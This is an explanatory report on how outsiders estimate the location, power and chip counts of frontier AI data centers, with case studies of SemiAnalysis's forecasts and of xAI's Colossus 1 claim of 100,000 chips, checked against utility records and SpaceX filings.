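# Open-source investigations of frontier AI data centers, 2024 to 2026

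## What outsiders can see of an AI data center, and what counts as a check

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses the specialized chips used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Owners of the largest ones publish little about them. Since 2024, analysts, researchers, lawyers and journalists have tried to work out from public evidence where these sites are, how much electricity they use, and whether company claims about them are true. They have used satellite and aerial photographs, thermal cameras, permits, records requests and calculations. Some of their answers could be checked in 2026, when SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, filed documents for a public sale of shares. The documents included figures for xAI's two data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2.

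Data centers of all kinds used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in the United States in 2023, or about 4.4 percent of national consumption, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The newest AI sites stand out because they concentrate so much demand in one place. The largest site tracked by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI has about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Amazon operates that site, in New Carlisle, Indiana, for the AI company Anthropic. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI also used satellite images to measure the area of such campuses: 0.39 square kilometers for Colossus 1 with its substations, 3.5 for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and 11 for Hyperion, which Meta is building in Louisiana.

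### Why a large site is hard to hide

Chips do no mechanical work, so nearly all the electricity they use becomes heat. A hall with 100 megawatts of computing equipment gives off close to 100 megawatts of heat at full load, and the operator has to move that heat outdoors. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, modern AI data centers therefore have cooling equipment around the building or on the roof, where it appears from above as rectangular units topped with fans.

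Backup generators and a substation usually appear alongside the cooling units. The generators, most of them diesel, stand in rows along the building and look like shipping containers, without fans and sometimes with exhaust stacks. The substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it is typically an open grey lot with transformers and cables, while in China and the Gulf it may be inside its own building. Epoch AI uses the cooling units, generators and substation together to tell a data center from a factory or a warehouse. Warehouses are the most common source of confusion. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a building of the right size with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

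Of the three signs, cooling is the best indicator of size. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at the institute, told 404 Media that it is "a very useful clue for figuring out the power consumption". The institute begins its power estimates by counting the fans.

Whether outsiders can detect a data center also depends on its size. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) asked how small a facility could be before outsiders could no longer detect it. They measure size in Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, 10,000 of which need about 10 megawatts. A facility of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, though the building may cover only 2,000 square meters. This is unusual enough to notice, because just 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. The equipment for 1,000 chips looks like what a hospital or hotel has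 on its roof, and a facility with 100 chips fits in a 12-meter container. An image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 detected every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10-megawatt threshold rests on this single analysis. The sites that matter most for this report are ten to a hundred times larger than that threshold.

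Heat from data centers can also be measured at street level. The Decoder reported that researchers at Arizona State University found air downwind of data centers in the Phoenix area was on average 0.7 to 0.9 degrees Celsius warmer than air upwind, with an effect extending about 540 meters.

Diesel generators and gas turbines pollute, so their owners normally need air permits. An application may give the number of machines, the power rating of each and sometimes the building plans. Operators have often sized backup generators to carry the whole site, so their total capacity is a rough guide to the site's peak demand. Epoch AI warns that this is becoming less true of the largest AI sites.

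Satellite images have limits. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors. Clouds can block the view, and a recent high-resolution image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars. The Federation of American Scientists finds satellite images better for tracking construction than operation, because a finished site hardly changes when seen from above.

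### What stays inside the walls

Photographs of a data center's roof don't show which chips are inside, so analysts infer them from what the owner was buying at the time. Epoch AI assumes that chips are installed one quarter after they are sold. The assumption matters because newer chips do far more computing per watt, so two halls with the same fans can differ severalfold in computing capacity. The one partial view inside comes from images taken before the roof goes on, which may show the foundations and suggest how many rows of equipment the builder has planned.

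Utilization, the share of capacity in use, is just as hard to see. Analysts can count cooling towers, but a still photograph doesn't show how fast the fans are spinning, so they can estimate only the load the site could support. Thermal images help show whether a given machine is running.

The third unknown is the tenant. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists Google DeepMind as the user of a Google campus in Nebraska but marks the entry "speculative". Outsiders could not have identified the tenant at Colossus from the buildings, but SpaceX disclosed it in a filing. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), SpaceX stated that Anthropic had agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at both sites.

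Such limits led the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz to argue in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, since chip quantity, chip type and power consumption are hard to extract from them. The Federation of American Scientists answers that images can still verify visible construction and support broad estimates of capacity. The two positions are compatible, because analysts can count outdoor equipment in an image but must then infer heat from the equipment, power from the heat, and chips from the power, with an assumption at each step.

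### Megawatts of what?

Much apparent disagreement about these sites comes from people measuring different things. Epoch AI separates the levels, each of which contains the one before.

*Server power* is the electricity used by the AI servers alone: the AI chips together with the ordinary processors, memory and connections in the same machines. *IT power* adds the rest of the computing equipment, chiefly the network switches between servers and the machines that manage them. *Facility power* is everything the site draws, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. When the number and type of chips are known, the arithmetic is short:

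IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor 1.14 is the ratio of IT power to server power in Nvidia's reference design for its GB200 systems, and consultation with experts supported it. Multiplying IT power by the *peak PUE* gives facility power. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is ordinarily the energy a whole facility uses over some period divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Peak PUE divides the facility's power capacity by that of its computing equipment, so it describes the site at full load. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. The 1.4 is a rough estimate because it averages two published figures, 1.44 and 1.35, and the first is an ordinary average PUE. Epoch AI expects the peak ratio to be slightly higher than the average one.

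Take a site with 100,000 chips and a server power of 2 kilowatts per chip:

| Level | What it adds | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | Rated power of the AI chips | 131 |
| Server power | Other parts inside the servers | 200 |
| IT power | Network switches, management machines | 228 |
| Facility power, at a peak PUE of 1.4 | Cooling, lighting, electrical losses | 319 |

An executive could correctly describe this site as 200 megawatts while an engineer at the local utility describes it as 319 megawatts. The first row uses the institute's ratio of 1.53 between server power and chip power. Multiplying the three factors gives a facility power of 2.44 times the rated power of the chips, which Epoch AI elsewhere rounds to 2.5.

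SpaceX's published power figures don't make clear which equipment they cover. The company gave the first cluster at Colossus 2 as about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) treats this as server power and adds 14 percent for the switches between servers, which gives 239 megawatts of IT power. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the registration document that companies file before selling shares to the public, uses another measure, "Nameplate Compute Draw". It defines this as the number of installed chips times their "all-in" power draw, without cooling or distribution losses, but doesn't specify whether "all-in" includes the switches.

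*Nameplate capacity* usually means the most power a generator is rated to produce. Ten turbines rated at 16 megawatts each have a combined nameplate capacity of 160 megawatts, even if four are in reserve or none are running.

To compare sites with different chips, analysts convert computing capacity into *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak performance on 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI training. Epoch AI divides a site's total peak rate by 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, the peak for one H100. Nvidia's data sheet gives twice that figure because it assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips part of the calculation and that most training does not use. By Epoch AI's measure, the 110,000 processors in the first Colossus 2 cluster equal 278,000 H100s, or about two and a half each. The unit measures theoretical peak speed, so it does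 not show how heavily the chips are used.

Chip counts can be off by a factor of two because Nvidia's GB200 is a "superchip" that contains two B200 processors. "50,000 GB200s" might therefore mean 50,000 or 100,000 B200s, though in the institute's experience people in the industry usually mean the smaller number. Figures also differ when one source describes a single building and another the whole campus, or when one gives what is running and another what is planned. For example, the institute put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts of IT power in 2026 and projected 1,531 megawatts for 2027.

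### Who is asking

Firms such as SemiAnalysis sell forecasts of capacity and construction to companies that want to plan or invest ahead of competitors. Nonprofit researchers such as Epoch AI's team, whose mapping TechSpot described, publish their estimates openly to make the industry more transparent. Environmental lawyers, such as those from the Southern Environmental Law Center working in Memphis, want to know whether a company is running more turbines than its permits allow. Reporters want to find out whether an executive's boast is true and how a new site affects its neighbors. Academics study data centers' effects, such as the warm air in Phoenix. Some policy researchers want to know whether governments could verify an international agreement to limit AI.

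These aims affect which mistakes matter. Someone who sells forecasts benefits from being early and can tolerate being somewhat wrong. A lawyer who alleges unpermitted turbines only needs to show that there are more than the law allows, and would much rather undercount than overcount.

### What counts as a check

An outside estimate should be scored only against a figure that was obtained independently, was published later, and refers to the same date and unit. Each of these conditions rules out comparisons that look persuasive.

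In an October 2025 satellite image of Colossus 1, the Federation of American Scientists saw a third substation about the size of a neighboring one rated at 150 megawatts, and inferred a similar capacity. It judged this estimate "broadly accurate" because Memphis Light, Gas and Water, the city's utility, had announced another 150 megawatts for xAI. But the utility made that announcement in May 2025, five months before the image, so although the inference may well be sound, the agreement does not test it.

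A check can also lack independence in less obvious ways. Epoch AI reports that its estimates from cooling equipment fall between 77 and 118 percent of its reference values, but discloses in a note that it tuned the model on those values. Its count of the chips xAI owns comes from its own analysis of xAI's data centers, so the count can't confirm the analysis (the institute leaves such overlapping data out of its calculations for this reason). Later revisions cause the same problem, so a disclosure can test only estimates that investigators published before it. For example, the 239 megawatts that Epoch AI now shows for Colossus 2 in October 2025 come from SpaceX's 2026 filing, so checking that entry against the filing would compare SpaceX's figure with itself.

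Dates matter when checking an estimate because these sites grow fast. The same page lists Colossus 2 at 490 megawatts of IT power on April 6, 2026, and 946 on June 15. A correct estimate from April would look too low by about half if compared with the June figure.

Of these disclosures, securities filings deserve the most trust, because false statements in them can lead to costly lawsuits. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 (*15 USC 77k*), investors may sue everyone who signed a registration statement if it contained an untrue statement of a material fact when it took effect. The law firm Bracewell (2023) describes this as perhaps the easiest securities claim for an investor to bring and the hardest for a defendant to resist. But a company can define its terms broadly without stating anything false. SpaceX, for example, defines "gigawatt-scale" as covering facilities "designed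 to generate, transmit, or consume" about a gigawatt or more, so the label can fit a site that is drawing much less.

Records from regulators and public utilities come next. An agency isn't trying to attract investors, and its record of which turbines it has authorized is better than anything the company files elsewhere. But much of a permit file is the applicant's own plans, which go out of date, and a utility's records cover only the power it delivers. When Memphis Light, Gas and Water stated in May 2025 that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts, the figure excluded whatever the turbines on the site were producing.

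A customer's announcement ranks third. The customer knows how much capacity it has agreed to rent and would notice if that capacity never arrived. But the announcement may describe future capacity, and both parties like a deal to look large.

Executives' posts and company press releases come last, because they often give no unit or date and mix plans with facts. In April 2025 Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found from satellite images that the foundations were still unfinished less than three weeks before the announcement, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but outsiders cannot tell because they have no definition to consult.

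## SemiAnalysis's 2024 estimates for Google, Microsoft and OpenAI campuses

Writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024) described in *Multi-Datacenter Training* where Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were building data centers for their next AI models, and gave megawatt figures for many of the sites. They argued that no single site could get enough power quickly enough, and that the leading companies would therefore train one model across several campuses at once.

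Distance is the main obstacle to training one model across several campuses. During training, groups of chips process different batches of data and then combine their results before continuing. A signal takes about 43 milliseconds to make a round trip through fiber between the US coasts, and the chips may sit idle while they wait. Campuses less than 100 kilometers apart can combine results much more often. Patel and colleagues therefore looked for groups of neighboring campuses with fast fiber between them, as well as large individual sites.

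### The campuses and the numbers

Google had two such groups. In Iowa and Nebraska, its campuses at Council Bluffs, Omaha and Papillion are about 15 miles from each other, and a fourth, at Lincoln, is about 50 miles away. Patel and colleagues estimated IT capacity at close to 300 megawatts for the western part of Council Bluffs and more than 250 megawatts for Papillion. They expected all four campuses to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. Around Columbus, Ohio, they expected three campuses to total 1 gigawatt by the end of 2025. They also wrote that Google would be able to run gigawatt-scale training across several campuses in 2025.

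SemiAnalysis's most precise forecast was for a Google campus that it pictured but did not name in the text. It wrote that the campus had close to 300 megawatts and would reach 500 in 2025. In one photograph of a Google site, large cooling towers and shared water pipes served three buildings and could remove close to 200 megawatts of heat, which is also roughly the largest computing load the equipment could support.

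Microsoft's largest training cluster at the time, in Arizona, had no liquid cooling. Patel and colleagues estimated that each building there held about 35 percent less computing equipment than a Google building of similar floor area. They also argued that the companies' published PUE figures, 1.1 for Google and 1.223 for Microsoft, understated the difference in efficiency because PUE counts the fans inside servers as computing equipment. Those fans use 15 percent or more of the power of an air-cooled server but less than 5 percent in a liquid-cooled one. Counting fans as overhead instead, Microsoft used about 1.44 watts in total for each watt that reached the chips (1.223 / 0.85), and Google used about 1.16 (1.1 / 0.95). An analyst who applied Google's ratio to Microsoft's total power would overestimate the power reaching Microsoft's chips by about a quarter.

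The free part of the report has few numbers for Microsoft and OpenAI, and the detailed account of their campuses is only for paying subscribers. In the free part, Patel and colleagues wrote that Microsoft's Wisconsin campus would be larger than all of Google's Ohio sites combined, and that the two partners would be "first to a multi-GW computing system". Patel gave some of the evidence publicly a month later, in remarks covered by Windows Central's *A researcher claims Microsoft and OpenAI may have cracked multi-datacenter distributed training*. Patel said that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies, and that permits showed digging between certain data centers. Patel believed that Microsoft was trying to connect at least five large sites, with a combined power of more than a gigawatt.

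### The paid model behind the newsletter

Much of this came from a database that SemiAnalysis sells separately from its newsletter. An early description of the product, *Datacenter Model*, gives a count of more than 4,000 data centers. At the time, the firm was still training a neural network to read satellite images of them. According to the current description, *Datacenter Industry Model*, the database covers more than 6,000 facilities and over 200 companies, with data from 2017 and forecasts to 2032. Buyers get an Excel workbook with quarterly updates, and the sales team quotes the price on request.

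SemiAnalysis follows each site from empty land to working chips, using different evidence at each stage. Property records and permits show who is assembling land. Frequent satellite images, which computer-vision software scans for changes, show grading, foundations and steel. Once the building is up, analysts estimate its design capacity from the roofline, generator yard and cooling plant. Utility filings and public-records requests indicate when power arrives. The firm then compares the capacity of all sites with its estimates of chip shipments to see whether an operator has more chips than it can power or the reverse.

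Outsiders can check SemiAnalysis's work when the firm publishes an image and names the site. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) does both for a New Jersey data center that the developer DataOne was building for the cloud company Nebius. The target was 100 megawatts by the end of 2025, but an image from December 15 showed that chillers for the second 25 megawatts were still not in place. Anyone who buys an image of the same roof from that week can count the chillers. The estimate of "close to 300MW" for an unnamed Google campus can't be checked this way because neither the location nor the calculation is public.

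The larger gap is in SemiAnalysis's record of its past forecasts. In June 2026 Knuhtsen and colleagues listed several successes and no failures. One success was telling clients about delays at the data-center company Core Scientific before its customer CoreWeave announced quarterly results. They also pointed out that their forecast of what the big cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 percent in six months. That is evidence that the forecast was stable, but it doesn't show that the forecast was accurate. An earlier version of the product page advertised a quarterly score comparing the megawatts each large operator had promised with the megawatts it delivered, but SemiAnalysis offered no such score for its own forecasts.

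SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in appearing early and accurate in its predictions. Its free articles advertise its paid models, often several times each, and stories about having beaten the market give readers a reason to subscribe. Its buyers include cloud companies, chip and equipment makers, and investors, so some of the companies it assesses are also potential customers.

These buyers can hold the firm to account in ways that readers of a free newsletter can't. A cloud company can compare the model's entries for its own campuses with its meter readings, and a chipmaker knows what it has shipped. An investor who bets on a wrong number loses money. Any of them can decline to renew, and those who keep old workbooks could score every forecast in them. This gives some reason to think the firm doesn't produce its numbers carelessly, but the checking is private, so outsiders can't learn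 from it how far off the numbers have been.

### How the 2024 statements have fared

| Statement in September 2024 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google has more than 1 GW of liquid-cooled AI chips | Confirmed, but Google had already published nearly the same figure |
| One Google campus will grow from about 300 MW to 500 MW in 2025 | Still uncheckable |
| Google's three Columbus campuses will total 1 GW by the end of 2025 | Still uncheckable |
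| Google will be able to train at gigawatt scale across campuses in 2025 | Training across sites confirmed; scale and date still uncheckable |
| Google's four Iowa and Nebraska campuses will form a gigawatt-scale cluster by 2026 | Still uncheckable |
| Microsoft plans to link distant campuses for training | Confirmed |
| Microsoft's Wisconsin campus will exceed all of Google's Ohio sites | Still uncheckable |
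| Microsoft and OpenAI will be first to a multi-gigawatt system | Still uncheckable, though later events count against it |

No row reads "wrong", partly because several of the statements have no date or no named site and so could hardly fail.

The liquid-cooling figure is the best supported, but Google's chief executive had given almost the same number four months earlier. In *Google I/O 2024*, Pichai (2024) put the company's liquid-cooling capacity at "nearly 1 gigawatt and growing". Two Google engineers, Padilla and Iyengar (2025), later wrote in *Evolution of Google's IT Liquid Cooling* that the company had deployed more than 1 gigawatt by the end of 2024. Google's figures are for the capacity of its cooling systems, which its chips may not fully use, while Patel and colleagues described the capacity of the chips.

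SemiAnalysis also wrote that Google had "millions" of liquid-cooled TPUs, its own AI chips. This is plausible. StorageReview's *Inside Google's Plan to Deliver 1MW Racks and Cool Them Too* reports more than 2,000 liquid-cooled TPU pods in 2025, and a pod of the first liquid-cooled generation had 1,024 chips. If every pod were that size, the total would be about 2 million chips.

Google has published nothing that would settle the campus totals. Epoch AI's *Google New Albany* independently estimates that one of the three Columbus campuses had 333 megawatts of IT power in October 2025. If that is right, the other two needed a combined 670 megawatts or so for SemiAnalysis's forecast to hold. In the Iowa and Nebraska group, Epoch AI puts the Omaha campus at 237 megawatts in September 2026. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI are both estimating, and they may not count the same buildings, so a disagreement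 between them wouldn't show which was wrong.

SemiAnalysis's later work casts some doubt on gigawatt-scale training in 2025. Data Center Richness's *Data Centers 2026* describes a ranking that SemiAnalysis released around the start of 2026. The ranking put Google's Columbus sites above 1 gigawatt in total but assigned only about 500 megawatts to AI and the rest to ordinary cloud work. A gigawatt training run would therefore also have needed chips outside Columbus. In April 2026, Google Cloud announced that it could link more than a million TPUs across several sites into one training cluster. It gave no power figure and did not say that such a cluster had existed in 2025.

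The prediction about Microsoft's network was largely correct. Microsoft announced in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that its new AI data center in Atlanta had begun operating in October 2025 and had a direct connection to its sister site in Wisconsin. The two are roughly 700 miles apart, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. But Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025) reported in November, in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, that the first phase in Wisconsin was still not running, more than two years after Microsoft broke ground. The announcement confirms the plan to link the sites, but it is unclear whether they had yet trained a model together.

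That November article also shows where the 2024 report came closest to being wrong. By the firm's later account, Microsoft's new leasing of data centers froze after the second quarter of 2024, and the company eventually paused more than 3.5 gigawatts that it would have built by 2028. The freeze had already begun when Patel and colleagues, in September 2024, described Microsoft and OpenAI as deep in the most ambitious build-out ever. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) write in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* that the firm flagged the pause in its paid model in December 2024. Its newsletter article about the pause followed in April 2025. Meanwhile, OpenAI took its first large Stargate contract to Oracle, which makes it less likely that Microsoft and OpenAI together will be first to reach several gigawatts.

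That contract was for the site in Abilene, Texas, which SemiAnalysis says it identified early. Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified* that they had discussed Abilene's first phases "publicly" in the September 2024 report. The free part of that report mentions Oracle and the developer Crusoe but not Abilene. Any discussion of Abilene in the rest of the report was available only to people who had paid for it.

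### Did the firm foresee the Oracle deals?

In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou wrote in *xAI's Colossus 2* that SemiAnalysis's data had "called the Oracle deals many months ahead of the announcement". They did not say which deals they meant or when they had forecast them.

The most likely candidates are Oracle's contracts with OpenAI that summer. ITPro's *OpenAI is the customer behind Oracle's mysterious $30 billion cloud deal* describes an agreement to rent 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. In September, Oracle disclosed that its backlog of signed contracts had grown by more than $300 billion in one quarter (Shih 2025, *OpenAI signs large cloud infrastructure deal with Oracle Cloud*). Investors were surprised, even though the 4.5-gigawatt deal had been public for about two months (Efrati, *OpenAI's Spending Spree is Reordering the Cloud Market*). Anyone who forecast a jump in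 Oracle's business during those two months could have based the forecast on news reports.

The closest public forecast is from June 30, 2025. In *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) expected Oracle to benefit from "potential new GW-scale deals" with OpenAI, without giving a size or a date. They also cited a forecast by Oracle's Larry Ellison of more than $130 billion in new contracts over twelve months, which they took as confirming their expectations. Oracle's backlog then grew by more than twice that amount in a single quarter, so the article was right about the direction but gave no sign of the scale. It mentions an earlier forecast, dated February 2025, but that was of Oracle's capital spending, not of particular deals. No dated forecast of the deals is public, so the claim can't be checked.

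### SpaceX in 2027

SemiAnalysis's boldest current forecasts are for SpaceX. In August 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues judged that SpaceX was on track to build about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027. They expected it to have only 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026. Elon Musk had earlier spoken of adding 6 to 8 gigawatts in 2027, and possibly more than 10.

Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) reported in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that by November SpaceX had raised its own estimate to about 13 gigawatts in 2027, roughly as much data-center capacity as Google had built since 1999. They called this possible and wrote that they had already "identified" more than 9 gigawatts of it, including 3.6 gigawatts under construction. They also found that Musk controlled more than 8 gigawatts of power supply, which was less than the data-center capacity due to come online.

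"Identified" could cover a wide range of certainty. The sites Knuhtsen and colleagues discuss range from buildings under construction at Colossus 2 to a planned chip factory in Texas that they think will "likely" include a data center. They write that clients received much of this information first, in notes of June 23 and September 14. By their account, the June note mentioned a possible 5-to-10-gigawatt order six weeks before Musk spoke. Like the Oracle forecast, the notes are not public.

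These forecasts cannot be checked until the end of 2027, and the result will depend on what the 13 gigawatts means. It could be capacity added during 2027 or total capacity at the end of that year, which would include the 2 gigawatts expected by the end of 2026. It could also be facility power or IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, sites drawing 13 gigawatts would have about 9.3 gigawatts of computing equipment.

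## xAI's first Memphis data center: checking the claim of 100,000 chips

Unlike several of SemiAnalysis's 2024 forecasts, Elon Musk's claims about Colossus 1 had both a named site and a date. In the spring of 2024 xAI began converting a former Electrolux factory in Memphis to hold 100,000 Nvidia H100s. The site's grid power came through Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), which answered questions about the project at public meetings. Outsiders could therefore compare the number of chips with the electricity available to run them.

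Musk made the claim twice. In a July 22, 2024 post reproduced by Converge Digest, he wrote that training had started at about 4:20 that morning and described a cluster of 100,000 liquid-cooled H100s on a single network. In a September 2 post covered by Fortune (2024), he wrote that xAI had brought the 100,000-chip cluster online over the weekend, 122 days after starting. Photographs and visitors could show whether the chips were in the building. People argued about whether xAI could run them all at once, which depended largely on power.

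### The dispute over power

Dylan Patel, who heads SemiAnalysis, at first thought the site couldn't have enough power for 100,000 chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk powers new 'World's Fastest AI Data Center'*, Patel wrote on X that the site was drawing only 7 megawatts from the grid, enough for about 4,000 chips. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal corporation that supplies the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, could provide 50 megawatts from August 1 at the earliest, but xAI hadn't signed the agreement. A 150-megawatt substation on the site would not be ready until the last quarter of the year.

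Patel then found 14 mobile gas generators in satellite images. On July 23 Patel posted that they seemed to be 2.5-megawatt units, or 35 megawatts in all. With 8 megawatts from the grid, the generators could run one "island" of about 32,000 chips "if you're limiting power some". With 50 megawatts from the grid, xAI could run two islands. To reach 100,000 chips, it would need either more generators or a substation ahead of schedule. Data Center Dynamics reported SemiAnalysis's estimate of 32,000 chips and added that the rest were due by the fourth quarter.

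MLGW's statements support Patel's account of the grid. Its chief executive, Doug McGowen, told the city council in July that the utility would expand a nearby substation to 50 megawatts by August 1, according to the television station WREG. MLGW's *Community Q&A on xAI* (2024), a set of slides for a public meeting on August 10, listed 8 megawatts of immediate capacity and 50 megawatts by August 1. It listed the 150-megawatt substation for 2025, later than Patel had expected.

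The larger supply took much longer. On August 1 MLGW's general counsel, Sink (2024), wrote to TVA's board that the utility would require upgrades before serving a 150-megawatt load, which the board had yet to approve. The board approved it in November, LPM (2024) reported. xAI had committed to installing batteries and showing that it could cut its demand at 30 minutes' notice. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 xAI was still waiting for the power and using generators. According to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025), the full 150 megawatts arrived on May 1, 2025, eight months after Musk's second post.

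The evidence on the generators was weaker. Tom's Hardware named the supplier as VoltaGrid, while Data Center Dynamics named Quantum Fuel Systems. On August 26, local and environmental groups, with lawyers from the Southern Environmental Law Center, sent the county health department a letter titled *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (Pearson, Adams, Cupples and colleagues, 2024). They counted at least 18 gas turbines in satellite images. Four were 16-megawatt machines whose make and model were visible from the edge of the property. The groups couldn't identify the other 14, which were smaller.

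For those 14 generators, the letter used the reported figure of 2.5 megawatts each, citing the Tom's Hardware article about Patel's posts. It warned that the figure apparently came from an X user's reading of satellite images. The letter therefore repeats the July estimate of the generators' output without confirming it. The four large turbines were new information and added 64 megawatts.

### How many chips could the supply have run?

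A month before the dispute, Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, had worked out how much power such a cluster needs. An H100 uses up to 700 watts. The processors, network cards and power supplies in the same server add about 575 watts per chip, and switches, storage and other equipment add roughly 10 percent more:

(700 W + 575 W) × 1.10 ≈ 1,400 W per chip, or 140 megawatts for 100,000 chips

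Patel and Nishball put the total at about 150 megawatts, and Patel used a figure of 155 megawatts in July. Both figures are for IT power. They estimated the cluster's annual consumption at 1.59 terawatt-hours, an average of about 181 megawatts, which presumably includes cooling.

In July 2024 the site had 43 megawatts of power, 35 from generators and 8 from the grid, enough for about 28,000 chips at 1.55 kilowatts each. Patel's figure of 32,000 chips leaves 1.34 kilowatts for each, so they would have needed a power limit. The calculation has to include the rest of the server, because a chip can't run without it. Counting only the chip's own 700 watts would give 61,000 chips.

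The table repeats the calculation for each amount of power that may have been available that summer. The last column allows for cooling by using 1.95 kilowatts per chip. This is Epoch AI's current figure for the cluster's IT power (139 megawatts), multiplied by Epoch's default peak PUE of 1.4 and divided by 100,000 chips.

| Supply in 2024 | Megawatts | Chips at 1.55 kW | Chips at 1.95 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
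| July: 14 generators, 8 MW from the grid | 43 | 28,000 | 22,000 |
| August: 14 generators, 50 MW from the grid | 85 | 55,000 | 44,000 |
| Late August: 18 turbines, 8 MW from the grid | 107 | 69,000 | 55,000 |
| Late August: 18 turbines, 50 MW from the grid | 149 | 96,000 | 77,000 |

Every row assumes that all the machines ran at their full rating with none in reserve, so the figures are upper limits for each supply. Even so, the July claim was false if it meant that 100,000 chips were training, because xAI had power for less than a third of them.

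The assessment for September depends largely on whether xAI received the 50 megawatts. MLGW planned to have that substation capacity by August 1, but the plan doesn't show how much power xAI drew. MLGW's *2025 xAI Update* (2025) lists only 8 megawatts from the old substation and 142 from the new one. The old substation may never have supplied more than 8 megawatts, or xAI may have drawn 50 for a time and then cut back when the new substation opened, to keep its total at the approved 150.

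The 1.95 kilowatts per chip in the last column is probably too high for this building. The Chamber said xAI's "Phase I" reached full operation on 150 megawatts of grid power. If Phase I was the first 100,000 chips, the whole facility needed only about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. That is plausible because computing equipment rarely draws its maximum power. SemiAnalysis puts the typical draw for AI training at somewhat more than 80 percent of rated IT power. At 80 percent, a 139-megawatt cluster would draw 111 megawatts, leaving 39 of the 150 for cooling and losses.

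The power available on September 2 was therefore enough for perhaps 70,000 to 100,000 chips, if all 18 turbines were working. Pearson and colleagues also saw three more turbines that did not seem to be running yet. If these were also 16-megawatt models, the total would have reached 155 megawatts even with only 8 megawatts from the grid. xAI could then have run all 100,000 chips without the new substation, but almost all its electricity would have come from gas turbines on the site.

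### Were all 100,000 running?

Two people who knew about xAI's chip order and the site's power capacity told The Information that they believed fewer than half the chips were in operation in early September, largely because of limits on power or networking equipment. Networking was a plausible cause, since no other company was known to have connected 100,000 of these chips into one working cluster.

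Later that month Semafor reported, also from unnamed sources, that xAI had all 100,000 chips online at the same time that week. The two reports are compatible if xAI spent September switching on the rest. Neither gives enough detail for outsiders to check, but both fit the power calculations. Together they suggest that Musk's September post was about three weeks early.

The evidence that xAI had installed the chips is stronger. Patrick Kennedy of the technology site ServeTheHome toured the building and published photographs and a video. *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build* includes a disclosure that Supermicro, which supplied many of the servers, sponsored the piece. A sponsored tour is poor evidence about performance, but halls full of servers are hard to fake. Lockwood, whose notes on the machine draw partly on Kennedy's tour, describes four halls of 25,000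 chips each, with 64 chips in each Supermicro rack. At that density, each hall would hold about 390 racks. Lockwood also mentions rumors that the four halls were not designed to work as a single system, which would cast doubt on Musk's description of a "single network" even if every chip were switched on.

Satellite images add little to the evidence for 100,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists the site as having the equivalent of 25,000 H100s on August 11, 2024, and 100,000 on September 2. The September entry has the same date as Musk's post and doesn't mention an image, so it probably repeats his claim and can't be used to check it.

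SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) repeats the figure of 122 days for bringing the "first cluster" online. Counting back 122 days from the September 2 post gives a start date of May 3. Epoch AI dates the first visible work, a new road on the site, to April 24, 131 days before the post. The speed claim is therefore about right if "online" means that the cluster had started working. The filing doesn't establish that all 100,000 chips were running on day 122.

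### What the later disclosures confirm

SpaceX's filing gives about 130 megawatts for the first 100,000 chips. Two years earlier, Patel and Nishball calculated server power of 1,275 watts per chip, or 127.5 megawatts in total. The close match suggests that SpaceX's figure is server power, as Epoch AI assumes for Colossus 2. Epoch AI lists 139 megawatts of IT power.

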